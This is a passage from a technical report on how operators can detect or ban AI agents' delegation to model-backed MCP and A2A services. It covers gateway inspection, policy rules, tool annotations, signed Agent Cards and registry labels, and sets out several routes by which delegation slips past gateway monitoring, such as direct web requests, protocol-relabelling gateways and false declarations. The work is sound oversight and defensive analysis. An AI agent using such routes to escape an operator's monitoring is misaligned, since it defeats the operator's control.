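The largest number is more than 120 times the smallest, mainly because counting projects on a code-sharing site is very different from counting working services. Many servers are also short-lived. Padilla confirmed 464 servers in one round of tests and found that 41.6% of them had disappeared about three days later. An operator's list of approved endpoints may therefore need frequent updates, even if no developer changes what a tool does.

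Tounoussi and colleagues also looked for the projects that use these servers. Earlier datasets had not linked the two. They found 16,165 candidate projects and 9,200 entries in configuration files that name an MCP server, and matched 5,975 of these entries to a known server. An entry shows that a developer set up a connection, but they point out that an agent may never have used it.

### How many MCP servers are model-backed

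*A Baseline Assessment for the Agentic Web Technology Stack* (2026) distinguishes protocols for agents from protocols for context, but developers also publish whole agents as MCP tools. To measure delegation, researchers would therefore need to count the MCP servers that call a language model, and no published study appears to have done so.

The largest study of MCP tools, Stein's *How are AI agents used?* (2026), covers 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026. It divides them into perception tools that read data, reasoning tools that analyze it, and action tools that change something. Measured by downloads, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of total use over the period. None of these categories corresponds to "model-backed", because a reasoning tool may run a fixed calculation and an action tool may start an agent.

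Mastouri and colleagues came closer because they read the source code. They began with 116 official servers from a list that Anthropic maintained in July 2025 and could analyze the tools of 114. For each tool, they followed the code from the point where a request arrives to the first contact with an outside service. The results were:

| Type of server | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Every tool calls the company's existing web interface | 87 | 76.3% |
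| Some tools do | 14 | 12.3% |
| No tool does | 13 | 11.4% |

Of the 87 servers in the first row, 80 did little more than translate the agent's request into a web request and return the response. This is good evidence that many MCP servers are thin wrappers around software that existed before MCP. But the 88.6% figure, which combines the first two rows, partly reflects how the researchers chose their sample. They kept only servers from companies with a publicly documented web interface, which reduced the list from 279 to 165, and then dropped the less popular ones. The share among all MCP servers could be much lower.

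Five of the 87 servers had tools that used a model to produce or restructure material, a pattern the researchers call "AI-mediated transformation". These made up 28 of the 2,636 tools, or about 1%. This is the closest figure to a count of model-backed tools, but it can't be used as one because it wrongly includes some tools and misses others.

It can overstate remote delegation because it includes sampling. In the paper's main example, a tool from the data company Bright Data fetches a web page and then requests that the client's own model extract information from it.

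The larger error is probably an undercount. The researchers stopped tracing when a request reached the company's web interface, which may have a model behind it. Their sample includes the translation company DeepL, whose server has a tool that lists the languages it can translate from. A tool that sent DeepL a text to translate would look just as simple in the server's code, although a neural network would write the translation.

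A better count is feasible, and Tounoussi and colleagues have already collected much of the material. Their dataset includes 662,693 declared dependencies, the outside software packages that a project lists as necessary to run it. A study could proceed as follows:

1. Start with the projects in the dataset and remove duplicates and anything that isn't an MCP server.
2. Search the dependencies for model providers' packages, frameworks for building agents and software for running a model locally.
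3. Search the source code for providers' web addresses, the usual names of their API keys and sampling requests. This step is necessary because a server can reach a model with an ordinary web request and no special package.
4. Draw random samples from the projects that these searches flag and from those they don't. Two people then trace each tool by hand and record whether it reaches a model, who runs that model and whether it works in a loop.
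5. If the trace ends at another company's web interface, consult that company's documentation, and record the tool as "unknown" if the answer remains unclear.

The hand-checked samples would correct errors in the automatic search. A project may list a provider's package only for its tests, or because it contains a separate chat application as well as a server. If *f* is the share of servers that the search flags, *a* the share of flagged servers that really are model-backed, and *b* the share of unflagged servers that are, the overall share is:

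*p* = *f* × *a* + (1 − *f*) × *b*

Suppose the search flags 8% of servers, and the samples show that 75% of those and 5% of the rest are model-backed. The overall share is 6% + 4.6% = 10.6%. In this example, the search misses over two-fifths of the model-backed servers, so a count based on dependencies alone would be badly wrong. The researchers could account for the "unknown" tools by reporting a range, counting them first as plain and then as model-backed.

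The share of servers that offer delegation could still differ from the share of calls that use it. If one popular coding agent received more requests than a thousand obscure lookup tools, delegation could be common even though few servers offered it. Weighting servers by downloads or configuration entries would help a little, but only hosts, gateways and server operators have records of actual calls.

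The method also requires public source code. Many remote services keep their code private, and a delegation ban is hardest to enforce on those services. The study would be most accurate for servers that an operator can already download and inspect.

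## What a gateway can see in the traffic

An operator that can't read a remote service's code can still examine the messages its agents exchange with that service, usually at a gateway. The gateway can read every tool call that passes through it, including the arguments and the result, but it can't follow connections that the server opens itself. If the server passes the work to a model, the gateway therefore records an ordinary tool call.

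### How a gateway handles one tool call

A gateway built for MCP takes part in the exchange. It acts as an MCP server towards the agent and as an MCP client towards the real server, as Suez (2026) explains in *Agentgateway out the gate with support for the 2026-07-28 MCP specification*. Suppose the law firm puts such a gateway between its agent and the contract server that runs an agent of its own. The firm's client sends this request, shortened here:

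```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Authorization: Bearer eyJhb...
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: summarize_contract

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 40, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {
   "name": "summarize_contract",
   "arguments": {"contract": "SUPPLY AGREEMENT between Acme Ltd..."}}}
```

The gateway then typically works through six steps:

1. **Authentication.** The gateway checks the token in the `Authorization` header to establish who is calling. Snap's *MCP Gateway* describes a stricter version at the company behind Snapchat. An agent working for an employee presents a token that names both of them, and a call to a restricted tool succeeds only if both have permission.
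2. **Reading the request.** The gateway finds the method and the tool's name, either in the headers or in the body.
3. **Policy.** The gateway compares the request with the operator's rules. One sample rule in agentgateway's *MCP authorization*, `jwt.sub == "test-user" && mcp.tool.name == "add"`, lets a single user call a single tool. The gateway also removes forbidden tools from `tools/list` replies, so the agent's model never learns that they exist.
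4. **Forwarding.** The gateway sends the call to the server over its own connection.
5. **Inspecting the result.** The gateway can search the reply for private data or suspicious instructions before the agent receives it. Agentgateway has applied its text filters to tool outputs by default since version 1.7.0 in October 2026, according to Agent Security Index's *MCP gateways & scanners* (2026).
6. **Logging.** The gateway records what happened. Snap's keeps tool calls, authorizations and denials.

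These checks have to be automatic because the gateway handles so many calls. In the week ending October 11, 2026, Snap's employees and their main assistant, Casper, made about 1.6 million tool calls through it, and automated programs made several million more. A person can read a sample of the log, but the rules must rely on fields that software can match.

The July 2026 revision introduced the `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name` headers, which make those fields easier to read. A server can also have clients copy chosen arguments, such as a database region, into headers (Model Context Protocol, *Streamable HTTP*, 2026). In *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28*, Körbächer (2026) imagines a security team that wants to limit each customer to ten `execute_sql` calls a minute. Under earlier revisions, the gateway had to parse the body of every message to enforce this limit, and in most cases Körbächer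 has seen, nobody wrote such rules. Now the gateway can count requests by their headers.

The header only copies information from the body, so a dishonest client could put a harmless tool's name in the header and a different one in the body. Under the July 2026 revision, a server that processes the body must reject a request if the two don't match. Earlier revisions have no such check, so Model Context Protocol guidance is that gateways relying on these headers should reject traffic that uses those revisions. These gateways also have to decode tool names that contain unusual characters, because clients encode those names in the header and a simple text match would miss them. A gateway can avoid both problems by reading the body, which is somewhat slower.

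### MCP gateways and model gateways

A model gateway sits between applications and model providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. It receives an application's prompt, chooses a model, forwards the prompt and counts the tokens. It can also limit spending. agentgateway's *Release notes* describe a built-in price list used to log the cost of requests to common public models and count it against each user's budget.

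Many products now handle both model calls and MCP traffic. Agentgateway's *Introduction* describes a single proxy for model calls, MCP, A2A and ordinary web services. On December 2, ngrok announced in *One URL and one key for all your MCP servers* (2026) that agents could reach MCP tools with the same access key they already used for models.

An operator with such a product might reasonably assume that it has a record of all the model use its agents cause. In fact, it has a record of the model calls that its own software sends through the gateway. The law firm's traffic follows two paths:

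```text
firm's agent --> model gateway --> firm's model provider

firm's agent --> MCP gateway --> contract server --> server's model provider
```

On the first path, the model gateway records each prompt that the firm's agent sends to its own model. On the second, the MCP gateway carries the tool call to the contract server. The server then opens a new connection to its model provider from its own network, with its own key, so neither the server's request nor the provider's reply crosses the firm's gateway.

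The contract server's agent might call its model thirty times before answering. The firm's gateway would log one request, one reply and the time between them. A long delay may be a sign of model calls, but a slow database can cause one too. Merging the two gateways into one product wouldn't make the calls visible, because the server's traffic to its model provider would still bypass it. Only someone who controls the server's outgoing traffic could route those calls through a gateway.

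### What each kind of traffic reveals

The table compares five ways an agent's work may involve a model. The comparison applies to a gateway that can decrypt the traffic it carries and reads whole messages, not only headers.

| Traffic | What the gateway can read | Sign of a model | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP tool call | The caller, the tool's name, the arguments and the result | None in the standard fields | How the server produced the result |
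| Sampling, 2025-11-25 revision | A separate `sampling/createMessage` request from the server, and the client's answer | The method name | Any model calls the server makes itself |
| Sampling, 2026-07-28 revision | The same request inside an `input_required` result, and the answer inside the repeated call | The method name, but only in the body | Any model calls the server makes itself |
| A2A message | The caller, the message, the task's states and the artifacts | The use of A2A, which makes a model likely | The agent's model and tools, and usually any onward delegation |
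| Direct web request outside the gateway | Nothing | None | The entire exchange |

Sampling is the clearest case, because the server has to send its prompt to the client in readable form. Where a gateway must look for that prompt depends on the protocol revision. Under the 2025-11-25 revision, the gateway had to watch the open stream on which a server could send JSON-RPC requests. Under the July 2026 revision, it has to read the bodies of tool calls and their results, because the `Mcp-Method` header is `tools/call` for both the original call and the repeated one. A filter that reads only the new headers would miss every sampling request.

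Agents that can run code can bypass a gateway by making direct web requests. For example, a coding agent with command-line access can send a prompt straight to a model provider, and neither an MCP gateway nor a model gateway will see it unless the network forces all traffic through them. A gateway may also miss messages between a local MCP server and its host, since these need not leave the machine. GitHub's *MCP Gateway Specification* requires such a server to run in a container, an isolated package that the gateway itself can start and connect to.

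### A policy that refuses A2A and sampling

Suppose the law firm turns its delegation ban into five gateway rules. A real gateway would need them in its own policy language, but in plain words they are:

```text
1. Refuse A2A requests, under both current and older method names.
2. Remove "sampling" from the features declared to MCP servers.
3. Block any server request whose method is sampling/createMessage,
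   including one inside a result.
4. Allow tools/call for tools on the approved list.
5. Refuse everything else.
```

The A2A rule has to cover all three of the protocol's transports and pre-1.0 names such as `message/send`. The gateway can remove `sampling` because it acts as the server's client and so chooses which features to declare. The rule against `sampling/createMessage` is for servers that send a sampling request anyway, which MCP forbids. It should apply to replies to requests for tools, resources and prompt templates, and to requests for input from long-running tasks. It should check only the `method` field, because searching the whole reply for that string would block a harmless page of MCP documentation.

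The firm's approved list includes `summarize_contract` from all three companies that offer it. The policy then has these effects:

| Attempted request | Does a model do the work? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A2A message to the contract review agent | Yes | Refused |
| A2A message to the project's "Echo Bot" | No | Refused |
| `summarize_contract` on the server that relies on sampling | Yes, the firm's own | The call goes through, but the server can't get a model and has to return an error |
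| `summarize_contract` on the server that runs fixed code | No | Allowed |
| `summarize_contract` on the server that runs an agent | Yes, at another company | Allowed |

The policy catches all labeled delegation. It also blocks Echo Bot by mistake, which is a minor error. But it lets through the request to the server that runs an agent, because that request differs only in its address from the request to the server that runs fixed code. No rule about message content can reliably distinguish the two servers.

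The firm could take the agent's address off the approved list, but someone would first have to find out what runs there, and the gateway would only be enforcing what that person had learned. Real policy languages have the same limit, because their conditions don't describe the software behind a tool. Agentgateway's sample rules refer to the tool's name and the caller's identity, and since version 1.6 a rule can also match the MCP method. A draft access policy from a Kubernetes project (Kubernetes is a widely used system for running software across many machines) refers to the caller's account and the MCP method.

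The policy could even make the firm's position worse, because it blocks the one server that would have let the firm choose the model. If the company that runs that server switches to calling a model provider directly, its tool will work again under the same policy.

Commercial products don't appear to fill this gap. Agent Security Index lists 17 gateways and scanners for MCP, 12 of which are open source or have an open-source edition. Its summaries mention access control, spending limits, private data and malicious tool descriptions, but none mentions working out whether a tool uses a model. The summaries are short, so they may omit such a feature.

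### When the gateway and the server receive different requests

A policy can also fail on traffic that the gateway should be able to check. *Enterprise MCP gateway security in practice with agentgateway* (Guan, 2026) describes flaws that the agentgateway project fixed in version 1.4.0. In one, a rule could examine only part of a long request while the server received all of it. In another, the gateway could apply one server's rules to a request that went to a different server. A rule protects the operator only if the request the gateway checks is the same as the one the server receives.

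Delegated work often comes with long documents, such as contracts. If a request is too large for a gateway to read in full, the safe way to enforce a delegation ban is to refuse it. Agentgateway has returned an error for oversized MCP requests since version 1.6.

Guan notes that when agentgateway can't evaluate a rule, the failed rule blocks the request if it requires a condition to be true, but not if it was written to deny requests. The law firm's ban is therefore safer as a list of what is allowed than as a list of what is forbidden. The July 2026 revision removes one source of mismatches by dropping MCP's sessions, which had let a gateway reuse an old connection for a new request. A gateway may still read only part of a message, or change its meaning when converting it to another format.

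### Gateways that remove the protocol label

Some gateways convert between formats on purpose, so that an agent can reach many kinds of service in one way. ContextForge, an open-source gateway from IBM, can present an A2A agent as an MCP tool. IBM's *A2A (Agent-to-Agent) Integration* explains the procedure:

1. An administrator registers the agent with a name, an address, a type and any login details.
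2. ContextForge adds the agent to its MCP tools under a name that begins with `a2a_`.
3. A client calls that tool with an ordinary `tools/call` request.
4. ContextForge passes the request to the agent and returns the answer.

If another company ran ContextForge and registered a contract agent there, the law firm's client could delegate to it with this request:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 41, "method": "tools/call",
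 "params": {
   "name": "a2a_contract_review",
   "arguments": {"query": "When does the Acme agreement end?"}}}
```

The firm's gateway would see an MCP tool call. The A2A message would exist only between ContextForge and the agent, so the firm's rule against A2A would never apply. The prefix `a2a_` reveals the conversion, but it is one product's naming convention, and MCP doesn't require it. The prefix also doesn't prove that a model is involved. IBM's demonstration agent answers the query `calc: 7*8+2` with 58, which ordinary code can compute.

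ContextForge can also register the address of OpenAI's or Anthropic's model service as an "agent", which produces an MCP tool that is little more than a language model with a name. The administrator sets the type of such an agent to `openai` or `anthropic`, which in effect records that the tool uses a model. The usual type for A2A agents, `jsonrpc`, describes only the message format. Whoever runs ContextForge can look up an agent's type, but the documented tool call doesn't include it.

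Ordinary web services can go through a similar conversion. *Turn your REST APIs into MCP tools with Google Cloud API Gateway* (Pujare, Howell and Sjurseth, 2026) describes a preview feature that offers a company's existing web services as MCP tools without a separate MCP server. The developer adds notes to the file that already describes the service, and the gateway handles the rest of the conversion.

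One MCP address may therefore lead to a database, a remote agent and a model provider, all of which the caller reaches with `tools/call`. The server's name does little to help identify them, because when agentgateway combines several servers, its operator can replace the server information that the gateway reports to clients.

These conversions are useful and aren't meant to hide anything. An operator that runs the converting gateway may even gain visibility, because its own records show where each tool's calls go. But callers that use someone else's gateway no longer see the label.

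### What Uber's registry records

The best place to note that a tool uses a model may be the list that a gateway consults, instead of the traffic. Uber has one of the largest such lists that a company has described in public. In October 2026, Uber reported that its gateway hosted more than 800 MCP servers and more than 5,000 tools. The system keeps registration apart from execution:

- The MCP Registry is the catalogue. It lists the servers and tools, who owns them and whether they are switched on.
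- The Proxy Gateway handles the calls. It translates each MCP request into the format that the internal service uses and converts the response back.

A program called AutoCrawler regularly scans the definitions of Uber's internal services for new or changed functions. It creates an MCP tool for each one and registers it as disabled, so the crawler alone can't make a tool available to agents. According to Agentic AI Foundation's *How Uber Runs 60,000 AI Agent Tasks Per Week With MCP*, a language model writes the tools' descriptions from these definitions, and the service's owners can refine the descriptions and decide which tools to offer. A model may therefore have written the description of a tool that runs only ordinary code.

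It is unclear whether the registry records model use. Uber presents it as the company's single source for discovery, ownership and enablement, a list that does not include model use. Uber plans to add evaluation results and service levels (commitments about reliability). An agent could use these to judge how well a tool performs, but they would not show how the tool works.

Uber could probably add the information for its own services easily. The services' owners already decide which tools to switch on, and Uber could ask them at that point whether the service uses a model. The company also has the source code, and it runs a separate model gateway that was handling 16 million queries a month by 2024, according to the software company Speakeasy. If internal services reach their models through that gateway, Uber could check the owners' answers against its logs.

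Uber checks other companies' servers more strictly than its own because vendors have different standards for handling data. But Uber would not normally have a vendor's source code or a log of the vendor's model calls, so an entry about model use would have to rely mainly on what the vendor disclosed.

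## What servers declare about themselves

A gateway can't detect how a remote service produces an answer, but the service's provider normally knows and could disclose it. MCP servers can attach hints about behaviour to their tools, A2A agents can sign their cards, and registries can add their own labels, but none of these has a standard place to declare model use.

### MCP's four hints

MCP added tool annotations in its March 2025 revision. Besides an optional display title, a server can give each tool four true-or-false hints, which Model Context Protocol links to decisions a client could make:

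| Hint | Meaning if true | Default | What a client might do if true |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't modify its environment | false | Skip the confirmation prompt |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite things, not only add them | true | Warn the user first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | false | Retry after a failure |
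| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with an open-ended set of outside entities | true | Check the output for untrusted content |

By default, a client should assume that a tool without annotations can do damage and reach the outside world. Many servers leave annotations out, and clients differ in how strictly they apply these defaults.

All four hints describe what a tool affects or reaches, not how it produces its answer. The contract server that runs an agent can correctly label its tool read-only, because the agent only reads the contract and a company register. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for C# developers, rules out side effects for read-only tools "beyond computational resource usage", and running a model uses computing resources. The destructive and idempotent hints have no meaning for a read-only tool. Even for a tool that writes data,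 idempotence concerns the effects of a repeated call, so the tool can still qualify if its model words the reply differently each time.

### Why the open-world hint is a poor substitute

The open-world hint comes closest to indicating that a server uses a model, since a server that calls an outside model provider reaches beyond itself, but the hint also covers tools that reach outside for other reasons. In *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message*, Ola Hungerford (olaservo on GitHub, 2026) gave explicit hints to all 18 tools in Everything, MCP's demonstration server. Of the three marked open-world, two use sampling and the third downloads a file from a web address and compresses it.

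A gateway that assumed the open-world hint means a tool uses a model would be right about the two sampling tools but wrong about the downloader, which runs only ordinary code. It would also be wrong about any plain web search, which is the Model Context Protocol's own example of an open-world tool.

The opposite error is just as easy to construct. The same definition gives a memory tool, which stores notes for an agent, as an example of a closed-world tool. Suppose its developer adds a language model on the same machine to condense each note. The model has no contact with outside entities, so `openWorldHint: false` is still accurate, but the gateway would mistake the tool for a plain one.

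Developers also draw the boundary in different places. The sales software company Outreach marks all its tools as open-world because they reach its own backend, according to its *Tool Annotations*, so the hint can't distinguish one of its tools from another. Even the Everything server's choices are debatable. It marks tools that ask the user a question as closed because such questions are a feature of MCP and not an external system, but the same reasoning would seem to apply to sampling, which is also a feature of MCP.

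### The dispute over hints that a client can't trust

A server can declare a tool read-only and then delete the user's files. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, raised this problem while reviewing the original proposal, writing that the information would be very useful if a client could trust it, but that it was unclear what a client could do with a flag known to be untrustworthy. Basil Hosmer went further and argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, including the display title.

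The final text is a compromise that defines every annotation as a hint and requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Each client decides which servers to trust and how much weight to give their hints.

This turns a question about one tool into a question about its provider, which an operator may be better able to answer. But Model Context Protocol reported in March 2026 that most clients treat installing a server as the sign of trust and make no finer distinction. These clients may therefore rely fully on the hints of any connected server. The same post found no client that let users filter tools by their annotations. The nearest equivalent was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users had turned on. A new hint would change little until client developers wrote code to act on it.

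### The proposals of March 2026

Five proposals for new annotations or related features were open in March 2026. In MCP's process, a "proposal" has no sponsor among the maintainers yet, while a "draft" has one.

| Proposal | Subject | Status in March 2026 | On the active list in April? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1913 | Trust and sensitivity of data | Draft | Yes, as a draft |
| SEP-1984 | Annotations for governance and user experience | Draft | Yes, as a draft |
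| SEP-1561 | `unsafeOutputHint` | Proposal | No |
| SEP-1560 | `secretHint` | Proposal | No |
| SEP-1487 | `trustedHint` | Proposal | No |

The last column refers to the Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, the founding document of an interest group that reviews these ideas. The group can only make recommendations.

None of the five proposals has become part of MCP. They don't appear in Model Context Protocol's index of accepted and final proposals, which runs to October 2026, and the July 2026 revision has the same four hints as before. The three without sponsors are probably dormant, because under Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines* a proposal becomes dormant after 180 days without a sponsor, and almost nine months have passed since March. A dormant proposal hasn't been rejected and can return if it finds a sponsor.

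None of the five appears to cover model use. SEP-1913, written by staff at GitHub and OpenAI, would let a server mark a result as sensitive, private, open-world or possibly malicious, and attach an attribution. kapil8811 submitted an experimental development kit for it to the project in *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*. The kit also covers where data comes from, where it goes and how severe an outcome could be. Judging by their names, the three dormant hints concern unsafe output, secrets and trust.

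The interest group's charter mentions two subjects that sound closer. The first, "agency", is undefined but might mean marking tools that act on their own. The second, "model preferences", is the subject of a later draft, SEP-2417. In sampling, that phrase refers to the client's model, not one behind the tool, so it probably means the same in the draft.

Another draft, *SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025), could indirectly help clients learn whether a tool uses a model. It proposes a request called `tools/resolve`, which a client would send before a tool call with the arguments it plans to use. The server would return the tool's entry with hints for that particular call. For example, a tool that can both read and delete files would no longer have to be marked as destructive when the agent only wants to read. The same mechanism would suit tools that use a model for some requests and a stored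 answer for others. The draft also mentions estimates of token costs as a possible later addition, and such an estimate would strongly suggest that the tool uses a model.

However, the client would have to send the call's arguments to get the answer. If the law firm checked `summarize_contract` this way, the server would have the contract before the firm decided whether to allow the call.

### Testing a "model-backed" hint

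Model Context Protocol's March post lists five questions for judging new annotations. They could be applied to a hypothetical fifth hint, `modelBackedHint`, which would be true if a language model may process the request.

The maintainer Jonathan Hefner objected to an early draft of the governance proposal because it wasn't clear what a client would do differently. The model-backed hint avoids this objection because a client that sees it could ask for approval before the call, withhold private data, log the call as delegation or refuse it.

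A client can act on `true` even from an unknown server, because the worst result is an unnecessary prompt or a blocked tool that doesn't use AI. A company might exaggerate its use of AI for marketing, but that does little harm to an operator that bans AI tools. The value `false` is useful only if the server's developer is honest and well informed. For example, the developer of a thin wrapper around another company's web interface may not know whether a model runs behind it.

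**Could `_meta` handle it instead?** Every tool entry has a `_meta` field for custom information, so a company that runs both the agents and the servers could start today. In this shortened entry, the last line is its own invention:

```json
{"name": "summarize_contract",
 "annotations": {"readOnlyHint": true, "openWorldHint": true},
 "_meta": {"com.example/modelBacked": true}}
```

Ordinary clients won't act on a key they don't recognize. Adding an unofficial hint to `annotations` would work even worse, because the data types in MCP's Python SDK drop unknown annotations. A trial in `_meta` would at least show whether developers fill in the field correctly.

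**Does it help reason about combinations?** The post borrows Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Users often combine tools from several servers, so the risk depends on everything in the session. A remote agent may have all three capabilities. The contract agent, for example, receives a private document, reads outside web pages and can contact other services. With the hint, a client would know that a single tool may contain such a combination, but not which tools the remote agent has.

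The model-backed hint is useful for logging even if some servers get it wrong, but a delegation ban relies on it as a contract, so it has to be true.

The hint would be useful when providers are honest. DialogBrain openly describes its `agent_handoff` tool as a way to delegate, so it would have little reason not to declare this in a machine-readable field. A gateway could then send those calls to a person for approval and count them separately, without anyone reading thousands of descriptions. OpenAI, which says its documentation server makes no model calls, could likewise declare that where a client would find it.

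The case against it is that a ban would reward false declarations. Take the earlier hypothetical operator, whose agents can reach 100 model-backed endpoints and 900 plain ones, and suppose that they all offer MCP tools and answer as follows:

| Declared value | Model-backed | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| `true` | 60 | 0 |
| No declaration | 30 | 400 |
| `false` | 10 | 500 |

A lenient gateway that blocks only endpoints declaring `true` lets 40 model-backed endpoints through. A strict one that allows only `false` lets 10 through, but it also blocks 400 plain endpoints. The strict rule blocks the 90 model-backed endpoints that declared `true` or made no declaration, so their providers lose business. If half of those endpoints switched to `false`, 55 model-backed endpoints would get through, more than under the lenient rule. They would make up about 10% of the endpoints that declare `false`, the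 same share as among all 1,000, so the declaration would no longer help identify which endpoints are model-backed.

The MCP project advises putting contracts in the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime instead of in annotations. This works for many risks, because an operator can revoke a permission or close a network connection, but not for model use on another company's machines, which the operator doesn't control. A model-backed hint therefore seems worth having for routing and records, provided operators don't treat `false` as proof that no model is used.

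A true-or-false value would also require a definition of "model-backed". An operator that allows translation but not agents couldn't tell from `true` which of the two a server uses. Separate values for no model, a single model call and an agent loop would serve more operators, but providers would have more ways to choose the wrong one.

### What a signed Agent Card proves

A2A has a stronger mechanism than a hint, but it protects a different kind of fact. An agent's provider can sign its Agent Card, and a client can check the signature. According to Ghumare, version 1.0 builds on JSON Web Signature, an existing standard for signing JSON data. The procedure has three steps:

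1. The provider converts the card, without its `signatures` field, into a canonical form with a fixed order and spacing, so that the same content always produces the same bytes.
2. The provider signs those bytes with a private key and adds the signature to the card. A value called `kid` names the key, and `jku` can give the web address of the matching public key.
3. The client obtains the public key, rebuilds the canonical form and checks the signature. If anyone has changed even one character of the content, the check fails.

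A valid signature proves that the holder of a certain key signed exactly this card, but not that the key belongs to a particular company. An impostor could write a card in the contract company's name, sign it with a new key and supply an address for that key, and the signature would still be valid. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* explains that the operator needs its own policy on which signers to accept, how to obtain their keys, which algorithms to allow and what to do when a signer withdraws a key. Signing is optional, so an unsigned card isn't necessarily suspicious.

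With such a policy, the law firm can be confident that the card for "Contract Review Agent" comes from the company it made an agreement with. This protects the firm against a forged card that would send confidential contracts to another address.

The signature covers only the card's contents, so it doesn't show what runs behind that address. In the example in *Card Signing*, from the agent-building framework AG2, the developer chooses a Claude model when creating the agent, then passes the signing key separately to the server that publishes the card. The developer could replace the model, or add a step that sends documents to a translation agent, without changing the card or its signature.

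A signature doesn't show that a person has reviewed the card, either. AG2 can adapt a card to each request, and it signs the new version automatically. Someone who took over the server might be able to get valid signatures the same way.

Signing could still help if cards carried more information. A provider could use an A2A extension to state on its card that the agent doesn't pass work to others. If the card were signed, the provider would find it hard to deny having made the statement, though the statement could still be false.

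### What a registry's label adds, and how long it lasts

A registry can publish its own assessment of a server, independent of what the server declares. PolicyLayer's entry *Agenttool MCP server*, for example, sorts the server's 84 tools into the categories Read, Write, Execute and Destructive and assigns each a risk level. It also grades the server F and marks its identity as unverified. The categories describe effects, much like MCP's hints, so a tool that starts an agent would probably share a category with one that runs a fixed script.

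On the Glama registry, *Dialog Brain* rates how well a tool's description discloses side effects, login requirements, rate limits and destructive behaviour. A good rating rewards a provider for openness, but a reader still has to search the description for the mention of a model. Stacklok's registry verifies signatures and build provenance, a record of which source code produced the software. Stacklok's *Tool annotations are becoming the risk vocabulary for agentic systems* proposes, as a next step, comparing the source code with the annotations a server declares.

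That comparison would be the most useful for a delegation ban. A reviewer who checks whether a "read-only" tool only reads could also look for calls to a model provider and add a "model-backed" label. At least for servers with public code, that label would be much better evidence than a hint. For a closed remote service, the registry would have to ask the provider, so its label would add little to the provider's own declaration.

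Even a correct label describes the server only as it was on the day of the review. Later updates differ in how easily a registry can notice them:

| Update | Change in the tool's entry | Can the registry notice without a new review? |
|---|---|---|
| The provider rewrites the description or arguments | Yes | Yes, by comparing the entry with a saved copy |
| New code sends requests to a model | None | Only if the provider reports a new version or publishes the code |
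| The same code gets a new setting that turns on a model | None | No |

MCP's change notices cover only the first row, and only partly. According to Model Context Protocol, a server that supports the feature should notify subscribed clients when its list of available tools changes. If the company with the fixed-code contract server puts an agent behind `summarize_contract`, the list stays the same, so the server doesn't need to send a notice. Build provenance doesn't solve this for remote services, because a caller can't confirm that the running service is the software the registry examined.

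The law firm would keep seeing the label "plain tool" until someone repeated the review. If a registry reviews each server every six months and such changes happen at random times, a wrong label lasts three months on average. PolicyLayer publishes the date it last modified a record, August 5, 2026 for Agenttool, so an operator can at least see that the entry is four months old.

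## Inferring a model from an endpoint's behaviour

Declarations and registry labels are only as reliable as the people who supply them, so an operator might prefer to judge an endpoint by how it behaves. A gateway can time each reply, compare the answers to identical requests and look for mistakes typical of models. These signals are some evidence of a model, but ordinary software can produce all of them too. In most published experiments, researchers also assume that a model is answering and try to identify which one.

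### Five possible signals

| Signal | Why a model tends to produce it | Plain tool that shows it | Model-backed endpoint that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-text input | Models take instructions in ordinary language | A keyword search | A tool that takes a customer number and returns a model-written account summary |
| Varied wording for the same request | Models usually draw each token at random from the likely ones | A tool that fetches a news site's front page | A tool that returns stored answers |
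| Delay that grows with the length of the answer | Most models write one token at a time | A database export | An agent that works for a minute and answers "yes" |
| Token-by-token streaming | A server can send each token as soon as the model generates it | A tool that streams a program's log | Most MCP tools, because MCP returns a result as one message |
| Model-like errors | Models can invent facts or contradict earlier answers | A stock-checking service whose copies disagree | A plain-language database tool that copies its figures from the database |

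Varied wording looks like the most promising of these, since ordinary code often gives the same answer to the same question. How much a model's wording varies depends partly on a setting called temperature. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token, so its answers should in theory be identical.

Even at temperature 0, a model often gives different outputs to the same prompt. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mainly to server load. A server processes several users' requests in one batch, and the batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The order affects the result because computers round after each step. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, after which the texts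 diverge. The post also explains how a provider can remove this variation.

Some models vary their answers to a repeated prompt far more than others. *The Great Pretender* (2026) sent each of its prompts ten times at temperature 0 and found that answers matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) tested two older models at temperature 0.7, and almost every run gave a new answer. A tool built on Haiku could therefore give the same answer almost every time. By contrast, the Playwright server, which lets an agent control a web browser, returns whatever a page contains at that moment. *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (Ding, Zhu and Liu, 2025) describes this content as diverse and unpredictable.

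A gateway also needs repeated requests to compare, and agents may not send any. The gateway could send its own test calls, but these can have side effects. For example, repeating a call to a tool that opens support tickets would open a second ticket.

Model-like errors are just as awkward to use. *Design and Development of an Intelligent LLM-based LDAP Honeypot* (2025) reviews earlier honeypots, decoy systems that security teams set up to study attackers, in which a model imitated a computer. It reports that the models had trouble giving the current date and time. But when Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, asked current models for the date without supplying it, GPT-5.5 got it right, while the newer GPT-6 models couldn't give it. A gateway that relied on this error to detect models would have identified the GPT-6 models but missed GPT-5.5, which comes from the same company.

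The company that runs an endpoint can also mask these signals deliberately.

### Experiments that identify a model

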